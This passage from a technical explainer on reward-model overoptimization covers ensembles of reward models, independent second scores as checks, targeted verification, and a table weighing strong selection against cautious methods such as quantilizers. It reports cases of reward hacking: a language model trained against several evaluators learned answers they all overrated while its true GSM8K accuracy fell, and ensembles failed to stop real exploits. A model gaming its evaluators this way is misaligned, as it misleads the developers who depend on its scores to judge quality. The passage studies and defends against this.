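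Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for quality. If the models' errors average out to zero, the result of optimising their average score approaches that of optimising the true reward as more models are added. Averaging does not remove the harm from errors the models share. The paper also explains that these errors matter more under stronger optimisation pressure, because the ideal optimiser in its analysis multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/τ), where a smaller τ means more pressure. An error of 0.5 therefore contributes a factor of 2.7 at τ = 0.5 and 148 at τ = 0.1.

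Reward models often share errors because developers build them from the same pretrained language model or similar data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differ only in their final training. It concludes that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, and describes several real exploits that they didn't prevent.

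*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when a language model trains against several evaluators. Progress was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on GSM8K still rose and then fell while the combined score kept rising. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly. A model can learn to repeat such answers during training, so selecting answers from a fixed base policy may be less vulnerable.

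### Using a second score as a check

A second score can also help estimate how much the first one overrates the chosen option. Let the two scores be V + x and V + y, where V is the true value and the errors x and y are independent and average zero. If the system chooses only by the first score, it selects for a high x but not for a high y. The chosen option's second score therefore equals its true value on average, and subtracting it from the first score gives an estimate of the overrating.

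In the earlier example, where value and error are normally distributed with variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 options has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. A second score with independent error of the same variance would average 1.8 for these selected options, so the average difference between the two scores would equal the full overestimate.

Using this second score for choosing as well improves the choice, but the score is then no longer an independent check. If the system picks the option with the highest average of the two scores, the winner's true value rises to about 2.0. Both scores now average 3.1 for the winner, so comparing them doesn't show the inflation of 1.0, because the system has selected for high values of y.

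The same thing happens more slowly if a developer rejects results with a low second score and runs the search again, or uses the second score to decide when to stop. Each decision favours options whose second score overstates their quality. A developer who wants both the better choice and an unbiased estimate needs a third measurement that hasn't influenced any decision, or a hidden evaluation that returns very little information.

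Even a second score that the search never used will miss any errors it shares with the first, as happened in the molecule tests, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right. A large gap is more informative, as long as the two scores use the same scale and agreed on ordinary options before the search.

### Checking the true objective where the search has gone

Distrust isn't always enough. Khattar and colleagues tried a rule for their robot that discards every action the faulty simulator predicts to be unsafe. Among the actions the robot still chose, the number that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No rule that uses only the simulator's predictions can remove these actions, because the simulator predicts they are safe, so someone has to measure what really happens.

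Which answers developers check matters as much as how many they check. In the trap example, a random sample of 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing a trap. If the developers instead score 50,000 answers and check the 100 with the highest scores, about 50 of these will be traps. Scoring an answer usually takes much less work than checking it, so developers can score many answers and check only those that strong selection would return.

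HedgeTune can use such checks to find where quality starts to fall, and they can help estimate the angle θ in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. They can also become training data for a better score, as when new measurements along the search path corrected a surrogate's slope. Each replacement carries the risk described earlier for a long series of decisions.

New labels don't help in every case. Khattar and colleagues used the error-free simulator to refit the score's weights on safety and task progress. In one group of tasks with a simulated person nearby, the robot completed 43 of 50 episodes safely, up from 34 with the old weights. On 57 tasks not used for fitting, the new weights hardly changed the rate for an arm that responded too strongly, and they made results worse for one that responded too weakly. Changing two weights can't correct a wrong prediction of how the arm moves.

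### What caution costs when the score is right

Methods that optimize the score less strongly or trust it less all give up some value when the highest-scoring options really are the best. For example, suppose 89.9% of a base policy's answers are poor, with a score and true value of 0. Another 10% are good, with a score and true value of 0.8. The remaining 0.1% are rare answers that score 1. In one version of the example, the rare answers have a true value of 1, and in the other they have a true value of 0.

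The table gives the average true value of the returned answer, calculated from these probabilities.

| Method | Rare answers excellent | Rare answers worthless |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Best of 45 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-Poisson, 46 candidates on average | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Soft best-of-1,000, λ = 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
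| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Best of 1,000 with a penalty that recognises rare answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best of 1,000 by the lower of two scores with separate errors | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Best of 1,000, checking each choice before using it | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The methods that use only the original score, or a penalty for unfamiliarity, lose about 0.1 when the rare answers are excellent and gain more than 0.4 when they are worthless. They can't do well in both versions because the scores and probabilities are the same in both. The last two rows avoid the trade-off by adding information. The second score helps only if it doesn't share the first one's error; if it does, the result falls back to 0.29. Checking works in either version but takes an average of two checks per answer when the rare answers are worthless.

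The settings also affect the results more than the table shows. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would return only rare answers, so its result would be 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.5 would return a poor answer most of the time in both versions.

Without further information, the best choice depends on how likely the rare answers are to be worthless. If that probability is 20%, a rare answer is worth 0.8 on average, so strong selection does as well as always returning a good answer, which is also worth 0.8. Above 20%, caution is better. If a bad rare answer did serious damage, with a value of −10 instead of 0, caution would be better from a probability of about 2%.
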